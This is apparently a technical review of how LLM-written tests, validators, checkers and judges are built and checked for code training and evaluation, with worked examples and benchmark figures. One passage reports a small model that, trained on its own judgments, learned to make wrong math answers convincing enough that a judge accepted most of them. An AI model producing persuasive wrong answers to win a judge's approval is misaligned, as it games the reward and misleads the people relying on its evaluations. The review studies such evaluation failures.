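*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Test Cases Scaling, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a test if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the task. In the second stage, the model also sees an incorrect program that it wrote recently, and it earns the reward only if that program also fails the test. Training moves to the second stage when about 75% of the model's tests agree with the reference solution. Xu and colleagues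 found that their smaller model earned almost no rewards for a long time if it started with the second stage, because it rarely wrote a test that the reference solution passed and the incorrect program failed.

One of the rewarded tests is for a program that takes the score of a football match at several moments and calculates the largest possible number of draws on the scoreboard. The test gives the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, and the expected answer is 4 because the scoreboard could have shown 0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3. The incorrect program returns 5 because it counts 2:2 twice, at the end of one interval and the start of the next.

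The model needs the reference solution only during training. Afterward, it writes several candidate solutions and one test for each, runs every candidate on every test, and picks the candidate that passes the most. Xu and colleagues tried this with older, small models on TACO, a set of competitive programming problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.4% of problems with a single attempt and 18.7% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. After training, the figures were 24.1% and 35.4%. The gain from choosing with tests rose from 4.3 to 11.3 percentage points, so the tests had become much more useful.

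Better tests, not better programs, explain that improvement. When Xu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write code, choosing programs by its own tests added 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points when they trained it only to write tests. Requiring wrong code to fail the tests also matters. In another comparison, with the 7-billion-parameter model, each candidate first had to pass one of the benchmark's own tests. The model's tests then added 0.9 points after training with the first-stage reward alone and 3.1 points after both stages.

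Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how often this method picks a wrong program when at least one candidate is correct:

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

Here *N* is the number of candidates and *K* the number of tests. The reference fails a random test with probability $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the lowest probability, across all wrong candidates, that the reference passes a random test and the candidate fails it. The first stage of training should lower $\alpha$, and the second should raise $\delta$. If $\delta$ is larger than $\alpha$, more tests make a wrong choice less likely.

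The formula is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting results. With the 16 candidates and 16 tests used on TACO, the limit falls below 100% only if $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha$ by more than 0.58. The formula also assumes independent tests and applies to one problem at a time. If the model has misread a problem, $\alpha$ may exceed $\delta$ for that problem, and more tests can then strengthen support for the wrong choice.

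The other method, RobustTests, comes from *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Veritas). A model first writes faulty programs for each problem, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests, since these are nearly correct. The model then writes tests meant to expose them. The system runs the reference solution to get each test's correct output, and keeps the test only if at least one faulty program fails it. From the remaining tests, it selects a varied set that catches different faulty programs.

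In a comparison using about 40 tests per problem, a Qwen3-32B model scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on the selected tests, and 65.4% after training on the dataset's existing tests. Both runs rewarded a solution only if it passed every test.

### When the reference is wrong

All these methods inherit any mistakes in the reference solution. If a system copies a wrong output into a test, the test becomes toxic as soon as a candidate has the same bug.

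Benchmark references have had such bugs for years. EvalPlus, the 2023 project that produced HumanEval+, added many tests to the HumanEval problems and used reference solutions to compute the expected outputs. The project had to correct several of HumanEval's own solutions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced a fault in a benchmark about tax rules to one line of the program that calculated the answers. The line left out the minimum of zero that the instructions set for an amount, and adding it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

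The same reference code can give different answers in different software environments. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific programming benchmark, reports five subproblems whose expected values changed only because the code ran in a modern environment.

In Test Cases Scaling, the "ground-truth" solution is a submitted program that passes all the tests in the dataset. Xu and colleagues used only problems with at least 50 tests, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that this solution has a bug.

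Candidate solutions can help reveal a bad reference. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) studies choices that task descriptions leave open, and it gives each task two references, one for each of two conventions. On eight tasks, a program that a model wrote without being told which convention to follow matched neither reference. The researchers took this as a reason to inspect the tasks, not as proof of a fault. In five tasks, they repaired a reference that differed in some unrelated detail, such as an exception type or a default value. They removed the other three because natural solutions used an approach that the task's design had not accounted for.

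### Inputs that break the rules

A correct reference solution can still produce a meaningless expected output, because a program usually returns something even for an input that the task forbids. RobustTests therefore also uses a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the task's rules. In an audit of about 3,300 problems, the validators rejected about 30% of the raw tests, although Zhang, Yan and colleagues saw no reference solutions crash. People then inspected the accepted tests and found that about 10% were still invalid.

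An example in the RobustTests paper shows how easily this happens. The task describes a network of points joined by edges and gives, for each point, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must find the length of each edge, which the task guarantees is a whole number of at least 1. A model wrote a test with six points in a row and the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. The system ran the reference on this test and used the lengths it returned, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 3, as the expected output.

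But with those lengths, the first point's distances add up to 33, not 15. No answer exists for this input. Moving from the first point to the second brings the other four closer by the length of the first edge, so the sum has to fall by four times that length. It falls by 3, so the edge would have to be three-quarters long. The reference solution only has to work on inputs that have an answer, so a correct candidate that does its arithmetic differently may return other numbers here and fail.

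Zhang, Yan and colleagues present this test as a successful correction. They do identify the problem in a similar test with eight points, where the reference returns lengths of 0, and report that it caused false rejections. Their validator checked the shape of the network and the range of each number, but not whether any set of lengths could produce the sums.

Invalid inputs harm training. Without the validators, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 67.8% to 66.0%, even though every expected output came from the reference solution.

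### Tasks with several valid outputs

Comparison with a reference also fails when a task has more than one right answer. If the task asks for any shortest route between two points, a candidate may return a different route from the reference and still be correct. *CodeContests+* (2025), an improved version of the DeepMind collection, estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large programming contest site, have multiple right answers.

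Chambon and colleagues handle such tasks by removing problems on which the correct solutions disagree too much. The alternative is a checker, a program that uses the input and the reference output to decide whether the candidate's output is valid. For the route, it would check that each step exists and that the total length equals the reference's. *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running code tests at scale, saves time by calling the checker only when the two outputs don't match exactly.

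A model can also make mistakes when writing a checker. The checker may accept an invalid route or reject a valid one that differs from the reference's. *CodeHacker* (2026) has a model look for both faults by trying to construct an invalid output that the checker accepts and a valid one that it rejects. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a model review and repair each checker after writing it. Most repairs made the validity checks stricter or the tolerance for rounding errors more reasonable.

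*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write validators and checkers, and tests each one before using it. For the validator, the model writes 40 sample inputs, 10 valid and 30 that narrowly break a rule. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most samples correctly. The system chooses the checker in the same way, using 40 samples that each contain an input, a candidate's output, the correct output and the verdict the checker should give. Because the model also writes the samples, it may misread a rule in the same way in both the samples and the programs, and choosing the best of three won't reveal the mistake.

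Zhou and colleagues compared the verdicts of complete test suites with the official verdicts on 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions were correct. OpenAI's o3 wrote the AutoCode suites. HardTests, an earlier method, takes its expected outputs from reference solutions.

| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
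| Original CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

The original tests rejected almost half of the correct submissions. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the false rejections in existing datasets to invalid inputs. Chambon and colleagues cite a supporting finding from CodeContests+ that only 67.1% of the tests DeepMind made by altering existing inputs satisfied the rules of their task. AutoCode cuts false rejections by almost half compared with HardTests, but it still rejects one correct submission in seven.

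On 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's test suites gave the official verdict on 98.7% of submissions, with 1.3% false acceptances and 1.2% false rejections. GPT-5 wrote these suites, and the submissions came from language models rather than people. Because the problems, the test writer and the submissions all differed between the two results, comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed. The wrong verdicts were also spread across many problems, with 14.4% having at least one among their 33 submissions.

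These figures describe whole suites, so they don't give the accuracy of a validator or checker alone. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the 40-sample selection for validators, false rejections rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. When they dropped it for checkers, false rejections rose to 1.4%, but both differences are within the margin of error of 0.3 points.

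## Using a model's own solution as the reference

A judge that has no trusted solution can write its own and commit to it before comparing the candidate with it. This is differential testing with a reference that may be wrong. It still has an advantage over predicting expected outputs one at a time, because a model that understands the task but would make a mistake working out an output can get the right value by running its own code. But if the model has misread the task, its program will contain the same misreading as its tests would.

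A judge accepts fewer wrong answers if it writes down its own answer before comparing. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou behind AutoCode) showed this on grade-school math problems. The wrong answers came from a small model that had trained on its own judgments and learned to make its mistakes convincing. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when it saw each answer together with an instruction to solve the problem independently, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though the candidate's answer was still in view. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it already had the ability to catch these errors.

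Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this method commit-first judging and finds it in none of the 24 relevant default configurations of eight popular evaluation tools. Nine of the configurations tell the judge to work through the problem while it can see the candidate, which is the version that failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine come from one prompt that developers copied from tool to tool, including its typo.

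Zhou also derives a limit on false acceptances. If the judge commits to its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{candidate wrong}) \le 1 - s$$

where *s* is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the candidate gets wrong.

When a task has only one right answer, a judge that uses its own answer as the reference will reject a correct candidate whenever that answer is wrong. If the judge gets 30% of these tasks wrong, it will reject 30% of correct candidates. But it will accept a wrong candidate only if both gave the same wrong answer.

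| | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's solution is correct** | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
| **Judge's solution is wrong** | Judge rejects | Judge accepts if the errors match, otherwise rejects |

For programs, the table also assumes that the comparison covers an input on which the two behave differently.

### Commit-first judging on four Python tasks

Gozel tested the method on four small Python tasks, in a loop that selects programs by their scores. In each of twelve rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight candidates, 96 in all. Half of a candidate's score came from the visible tests it passed and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The next round started from the two best candidates. A separate set of hidden checks, which did not affect the selection, measured whether the candidates were correct. A candidate counted as wrongly approved if it scored at least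 0.8 but failed the hidden checks.

Gozel ran the main comparisons with two random seeds. On two of the tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct code from the first round, so the judge had no chance to make a mistake. The table shows the other two tasks. Final correctness is the average share of hidden checks that the last round's candidates passed.

| Task | Judging | Wrongly approved, out of 96 | Final correctness |
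|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | Ordinary | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both runs |
| Interval merging | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Ordinary | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both runs |
| Duration parsing | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

The interval task asks for a function that merges intervals that overlap or touch. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The winning candidate under ordinary judging used this condition:

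```python
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

It also merges (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although these intervals don't touch. The mistake is easy to make if you think only of whole numbers, since none lies between 2 and 3. No visible test used an input for which the correct and incorrect versions give different results. The judge described what the condition does but cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

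With commit-first judging, the judge's own solution passed all three hidden checks. Candidates that merged too much no longer matched it, and the wrong approvals disappeared.

On duration parsing, where a function reads a length of time from text, the judge's solution passed only two of the three hidden checks. It failed to reject malformed text. Commit-first judging then approved more wrong programs than ordinary judging.

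### How a shared error hides itself

Suppose a duration parser should raise an error on the text "5x", but the judge's parser ignores the "x" and returns 5. A candidate with the same bug also returns 5, so the outputs match. If this is the candidate's only bug, the two programs agree on every input, and comparing them can't reveal it. A correct candidate raises an error, which the comparison counts as a failure. Adding more malformed inputs can add more of these false failures.

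Selection over many rounds can then spread the judge's mistake. In one of the duration runs, the final candidates had an average correctness of 0.667, exactly the same as the judge's solution, while their scores averaged 0.99. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the run had gone as well as the ones on interval merging. Gozel treats the exact match as an observation from one run rather than a general rule, and the other duration run ended well above the correctness of the judge's solution.

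A model has similar trouble when it checks tests it wrote itself. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged whether test cases for programming problems were correct. QwQ-32B recognized up to 90% of the official tests as correct, but when models judged their own tests, most of their mistakes were calling wrong tests correct. Asking the same model to look again is therefore weak protection against an error it has already made.

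Even a correct solution can mislead the judge when a task has several valid answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also finds that a reference does harm on such tasks. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied the values that agents pass to software tools, and had a model work out a reference value before seeing the agent's. This improved all six judges tested, although the paper warns that a reference can mislead judges when more than one value is valid.

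### Checking the judge's competence first

Gozel proposes having the judge solve the task several times and scoring its solutions on hidden checks before relying on commit-first judging. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, and Opus in only one. Opus's failed attempts contained variants of the same mistake about touching intervals, which helps explain why it praised the bug. Under ordinary judging, Haiku wrongly approved only 4 of 96 candidates on this task, compared with 90 and 93 for Opus. Neither model ever solved the duration task. Gozel concludes that competence depends on the pairing of judge and task, so a larger model isn't automatically a safer judge.

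Each model made only three attempts at the interval task. Even if the two were equally good at it, four correct answers out of six would still split three to one, in either direction, 40% of the time. The difference in wrong approvals makes chance a less likely explanation, but Haiku judged only one such run.

The result for Opus also makes its success with commit-first judging look less reliable. If Opus solves the interval task one time in three, both runs would start from a correct solution only one time in nine. In other runs, the judge might have committed to the same bug that the method removed. A system that uses this method should therefore check each solution before using it, as well as the model's average success rate.

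A larger problem is that a developer who already has reliable hidden checks for a task can run them on the candidates directly and doesn't need the judge's solution. The competence check is more useful when the developer has checks for a sample of tasks and wants to judge many similar ones. But if competence varies from task to task, as Gozel found, good results on the sample may not carry over to the other tasks.

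Without hidden checks, the judge can still compare its own solutions with each other. On the interval task, the correct solution must differ from the other two on some input, and that disagreement would be a warning that at least one solution is wrong. On the duration task, all three solutions were wrong and might agree, so comparing them could miss the error. The same problem arises when many candidates vote on an output, since they can agree on a wrong one.

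The hidden checks can be wrong as well. Gozel tried to trace each one to a sentence in its task description and found two that the descriptions didn't justify. One requires the interval function to leave its input list unchanged, and the other requires the duration parser to raise a type error on certain inputs. The experiment had already used both, so Gozel replayed all 1,642 stored candidates and found that removing either check would not change the number of wrongly approved candidates in any run. The correctness scores do change. On durations, the scores of the judge's solution and of the final candidates in the run that got stuck both fall from 0.667 to 0.5, so they still match.

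The experiment is small, with four tasks, two seeds for the main comparisons and judges from one family of models. Wrong approvals were possible on only two of the tasks. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has an interest in finding faults in them. Others can recalculate the correctness scores from the published tasks, checks and run records.

Other experiments support the main finding that the method depends on the judge's ability. Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, and measured how far each judge's acceptance rate for its chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate. Committing to a solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The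 judges committed to an algorithm sketch in these runs, but requiring a complete program gave similar results.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence outside programming. They gave 11 models their own answers as references. On a set of multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary judging once a model could answer more than about half of the questions correctly, though they expect this threshold to differ between datasets. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may penalize a correct answer.

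### Using a solution to remove tests: AceCoder

A model's solution can also be used to filter generated tests rather than to judge candidates directly. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this to build training data in *ACECODER*. They started with about 124,000 programming questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one in a standard format and wrote around 20 tests for it. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then wrote one solution per question. They deleted every test that this solution failed and dropped any question left with fewer than five tests, because it might be too ambiguous.

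| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 124,006 | 87,149 |
| Average tests per question | 18.26 | 15.87 |
| Total tests | about 2.26 million | about 1.38 million |

The filter removed about 880,000 tests, or 39%. The 36,857 questions that disappeared entirely account for about three-quarters of this loss if they started with the average number of tests. In that case, the remaining questions lost only about 13% of their tests.

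These counts don't show how many of the deleted tests were wrong. If the solution has a bug, the filter deletes the correct tests that expose it and keeps any wrong test that shares it. The probabilities from the first section show how much this matters. Let *c* now be the probability that the filtering solution is correct. The share of the remaining tests that are correct is then

$$P(\text{test correct} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{t\,[c + (1-c)\,\theta_1]}{t\,[c + (1-c)\,\theta_1] + (1-t)(1-c)\,\theta_0}$$

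Suppose that 70% of the tests and 70% of the solutions are correct, and that $\theta_1$ is 0.4 and $\theta_0$ is 0.1, as before. Filtering raises the share of correct tests from 70% to 98%, but discards 18% of the correct tests. If the two models tend to misread tasks in the same way and $\theta_0$ rises to 0.8, the share reaches only 89%. The remaining wrong tests all belong to questions whose solution is also wrong. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for AceCoder, but they show why it helps to have different models write the tests and the solution.

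Zeng and colleagues used the tests to train a reward model, which predicts how good a program is from its code, without running it. They trained it on pairs of programs for the same question. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to be at least 40 percentage points higher than the worse program's. The worse program had to pass at least one test. A correct program can still count as the better one when some tests are wrong, since it can fail three of 16 tests and stay above 80%.

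To test the filter, the researchers trained one reward model on filtered tests and another on unfiltered tests. Each model then chose the best of 16 programs for each problem in several benchmarks. With programs from Llama-3.1-8B, filtering raised the average score from 45.2% to 47.7%, with gains on all nine measures. With programs from the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it raised the average from 56.6% to 57.6%, but three of the nine measures fell. The largest drop was three points on HumanEval+, or about five problems.

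Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% when it wrote one program per problem in its default way. Even the reward model trained on unfiltered tests raised that score by 4.3 points, and filtering added another 2.5. The comparison doesn't show whether those 2.5 points came from deleting wrong tests or from dropping nearly 37,000 questions, some of which may have been unclear.

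## Letting candidates vote on the expected output: rStar-Coder and X-Coder

AceCoder relied on one solution per question to decide which tests to keep, so a single bug could delete good tests. Output voting uses many programs instead:

1. A model writes an input, or a small program that generates inputs.
2. Every candidate runs on the input.
3. The system groups the candidates by their output.
4. If the largest group is big enough, its output becomes the expected output.

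Candidates outside the largest group fail the test. The model never has to work out the expected output itself, and the system needs no reference solution. Unlike methods such as CodeT, this method also ignores any expected output the model predicted. But it works only if the correct programs outnumber every group of programs that share a mistake.

### Eight programs and one input

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from *a* to *b*, including both ends. For the input 3 and 7, the answer is 5. Three of eight candidates are correct.

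| | Outputs | Most common output | Label if more than half must agree | Label if 40% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five errors differ | 5, 5, 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 10 | 5 (right) | None | None |
| Four programs share an error | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6 | 4 (wrong) | None | 4 (wrong) |

In the first row, the most common output is right even though most of the programs are wrong. In the second, four programs make an off-by-one error by leaving out one of the ends. If the system takes the most common output, the test is toxic because all three correct programs fail it and those four pass.

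Requiring more than half of the programs to agree avoids the wrong label, but it also rejects the right label in the first row. If a fifth program made the off-by-one error, this rule would choose the wrong label too.

Generating more programs doesn't help when the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the answer right. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang et al., 2025) gives an example from Codeforces. The program has to replace the question marks in one string so that it contains the letters of a second string in order. GPT-4o, an older model, solved this with probability 0.07 and produced its most common wrong behavior with probability 0.23. In a vote among 100 programs, about 7 would therefore be correct and 23 would share the same mistake.

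This task also has several valid outputs. If the strings are "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are right, so correct programs can split their votes between them.

### rStar-Coder: agreement on every input

*rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft-led project, used output voting to build training data. A model wrote about 1.57 million new competitive programming problems based on 37,754 existing ones. The new problems had no reference solutions, so QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 16 solutions for each.

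The system ran all 16 solutions on at least 50 inputs and counted two as agreeing only if their outputs matched on every input. The researchers kept a problem only if at least 60% of its solutions agreed, which meant ten of the 16. For problems based on hard Codeforces tasks, they lowered the threshold to 40%, or seven of 16. That is less than a majority, so two groups with different outputs could both reach it. About 381,000 problems, or 24%, passed this filter.

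The method assumes that wrong solutions tend to differ from one another. Solutions with different bugs are unlikely to give matching outputs on 50 inputs in a row, so checking many inputs helps against them, but it doesn't help when solutions share the same bug.

The researchers measured accuracy on 64 expert-written problems that had reference solutions, with 3,150 inputs in all. Voting matched the reference output on 96.8% of the inputs. When GPT-4o wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, only 12.7% were right. This comparison changes the model as well as the method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from voting.

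The remaining 3.2% is about 100 wrong labels. The average doesn't show whether they are spread over many problems or concentrated in a few.

Requiring a match on every input can also discard good labels. Suppose ten programs each get one of 50 inputs wrong, and each fails on a different one. No two programs match on all 50 inputs, so every label is discarded. If the programs voted on each input separately, at least nine would agree every time, and all 50 labels would be right. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls strict matching brittle for this reason, and instead chooses the program that disagrees least with the others.

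### X-Coder: a separate vote on each input

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also builds training data from model-written problems, and takes a separate vote among candidate programs for each input. The most common output becomes the label, even if fewer than half of the programs return it.

The system then chooses one candidate as the task's official solution. It sorts the inputs by file size and gives the smallest quarter a weight of 1, the next two quarters 2 and 3, and the largest quarter 4. These weights don't affect the vote. The system splits the tests into two random halves and picks the candidate with the highest weighted score on one half. If that candidate doesn't also have the best unweighted score on the other half, the system drops the task. This guards against a candidate that did well by luck, but not against a mistake the candidates share, because the labels in both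 halves come from the same votes.

When each test's label is voted on separately, the labels for one task can come from different groups of programs, so there may be no program that passes every test. In the ten-program example, none does, even though every label is right. On X-Coder's model-written tasks, the chosen solution passed every voted test only 24% of the time. Some of the failures may come from wrong labels and some from wrong solutions.

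Wu and colleagues measured label accuracy on 500 tasks from TACO-verified, a checked version of the TACO problem set, with 20 tests per task. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. With eight solutions per task, 5.27% of the labels were wrong. The last column of the table shows what would happen if errors were independent and each program had a 14.4% chance of error on every input, a value chosen to match the measured result for four solutions. It also assumes that all wrong outputs agree, which is the worst case for a vote.

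| Solutions | Label accuracy | Label error | Label error if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 5.61% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 94.73% | 5.27% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 4.87% | 0.05% |

Independent errors would almost disappear with 16 solutions, but the measured error hardly changes. Most of the wrong labels must therefore come from inputs where the programs tend to fail together or where the official output isn't the only valid one.

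Mixing models helped somewhat. In another run on 500 TACO-verified tasks, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 89.91% accuracy, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave 92.55%. Four from each model gave 92.94%. The gain from mixing may come from the variety, or Qwen3-235B may have written better solutions. Accuracy with four DeepSeek-R1 solutions was 4.5 points lower than in the first run, so the exact error rate depends heavily on the run.

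Higher agreement among candidates can accompany worse labels. Candidates agreed more on inputs that a model wrote directly (82.0%) than on inputs made with a generator library (78.8%). But known-correct solutions passed only 77.4% of the tests with directly written inputs, compared with 87.9% of the tests made with the library.

People also checked 150 of the model-written tasks and found correct labels for 87.3% of them. An empty expected output caused 94% of the incorrect labels. These tasks asked for a function without specifying what the program should read or print, so the candidates presumably agreed by printing nothing. Wu and colleagues added a filter for this case.

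### Programs that fail together

Engineers relied on wrong programs disagreeing with each other long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

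Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight failed at once on two of those. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When the points do, the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson had debugged the specification beforehand and didn't blame it for the shared faults.

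Programs that fail on the same input don't always mislead a vote, because they may return different wrong outputs. But every result in this experiment was a yes or a no, so all the programs that got a given result wrong gave the same answer. The same is true of `starts_with_any`, which can return only True or False. On such tasks, wrong programs can differ only in which inputs they get wrong.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

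The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Changing the programming language didn't remove the fault. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 tests, and these must be mostly the same tests because the total for all languages was only 429.

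Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and counted the tests on which at least two members failed. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. But the vote can still be wrong when two programs in a group share a fault, and the worst groups failed 419 tests.

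The launch program is only one task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 competitive programming problems. Twelve models, mostly small or old, wrote solutions in five languages. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests.

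On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average rose to 71.8%. This is a problem for a judge because reliable labels matter most on edge cases. These shared failures may also affect X-Coder, which gives the most weight to its largest inputs.

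Voting among groups of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. For five programs from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Nogueira and colleagues counted a vote as successful only if more than half of the programs passed, so choosing the most common output could do better when the wrong outputs differ.

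It isn't clear whether these errors will become more or less alike as models improve. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more alike on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Programs can usually go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so these rates may not carry over to code.

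Dai and colleagues change the task to try to keep solutions from sharing the same error. The model solves the original problem and a related one that probably needs a different algorithm, such as working backward from the output to the input. The system then checks whether the two solutions are consistent. In tests with three older models, a successful check raised the probability that a program was correct by 16% over methods such as generated tests. The approach works only if the model doesn't misread both problems in the same way.

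### Searching for inputs that split the candidates

Voting also needs inputs on which correct and buggy programs give different outputs. If a bug appears only when *a* equals *b*, random pairs of large numbers will almost never expose it, so the buggy programs will give the same outputs as the correct ones.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The model receives a problem and the two candidates. It can run them, examine the results and try again over several turns before it writes a program that generates the final input. During training, it scores 1 if the input is valid and the outputs differ, 0 if the outputs are the same, and −1 if the input is invalid. The reward doesn't depend on which candidate is right.

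To choose among many candidates, the system picks random pairs and has the trained model write one input for each pair. It then runs every candidate on every input. On each input, every candidate in the largest group with the same output gets a point, and the candidate with the most points wins.

The table shows how often this method chose a correct program from 64 candidates, all written by a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Both voting methods used 512 inputs per problem. The random inputs came from generator programs written by the same Qwen3 model.

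| Benchmark | Random candidate | Voting on random inputs | Voting on searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The search improved on random inputs by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points, and by 1.5 to 5.5 points with candidates from a larger Qwen3 model. The advantage was greatest on hard problems. On the hard part of OJBench, the success rate for the smaller model's candidates rose from 11.9% to 20.7%, but on the medium part, random inputs did slightly better (82.7% versus 80.0%).

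Using more random inputs is a poor substitute for using better ones. On USACO, 16 of the benchmark's own inputs worked much better than 64 random ones, even though the system did not use the official outputs.

### What a split reveals

When two programs return different outputs for the same valid input, and the task allows only one correct output, at least one of the programs is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

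Splitting a group of programs that agree can make the vote worse. Suppose four of eight counting programs return 0 when *a* equals *b*, three are correct, and one is wrong everywhere. On ordinary inputs, the first seven agree, so choosing one of them at random gives a correct program three times in seven. Once the search finds an input such as 4 and 4, the buggy programs win by four votes to three, and the system always chooses one of them. In Ma and colleagues' results, inputs that distinguish more programs help on average, but whether they help in a particular case depends on which group is larger.

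To find out which side is right, someone has to work through the disputed input. One of Ma and colleagues' examples starts with the numbers 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79 and 96. Each move removes two neighboring numbers and scores the difference between them, and the numbers on either side then become neighbors. The program must find the highest possible total. Two candidates had passed all the benchmark's tests, but on this input one returned 159 and the other 167.

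A total of 159 is possible: removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores 21 + 61 + 77. No higher total is possible. One number is always left over, and the numbers on each side of it must pair up among themselves, so each side has an even count and only 98, 2, 25 or 96 can remain. Each side's total can't exceed the sum of its larger half minus the sum of its smaller half, which gives upper limits of 157, 99, 122 and 159 for the four cases. The right answer is therefore 159. The candidate that returned 167 did not apply the rule about which numbers are neighbors, and the benchmark had wrongly accepted it.

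## Scoring programs and tests together: CodeT and B4

Output voting ignores the expected outputs that a model predicts, because many of them are wrong. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeT, a method that uses these predictions despite the errors by scoring the programs and the tests together. B4 came two years later, from a different group whose first author is also named Chen.

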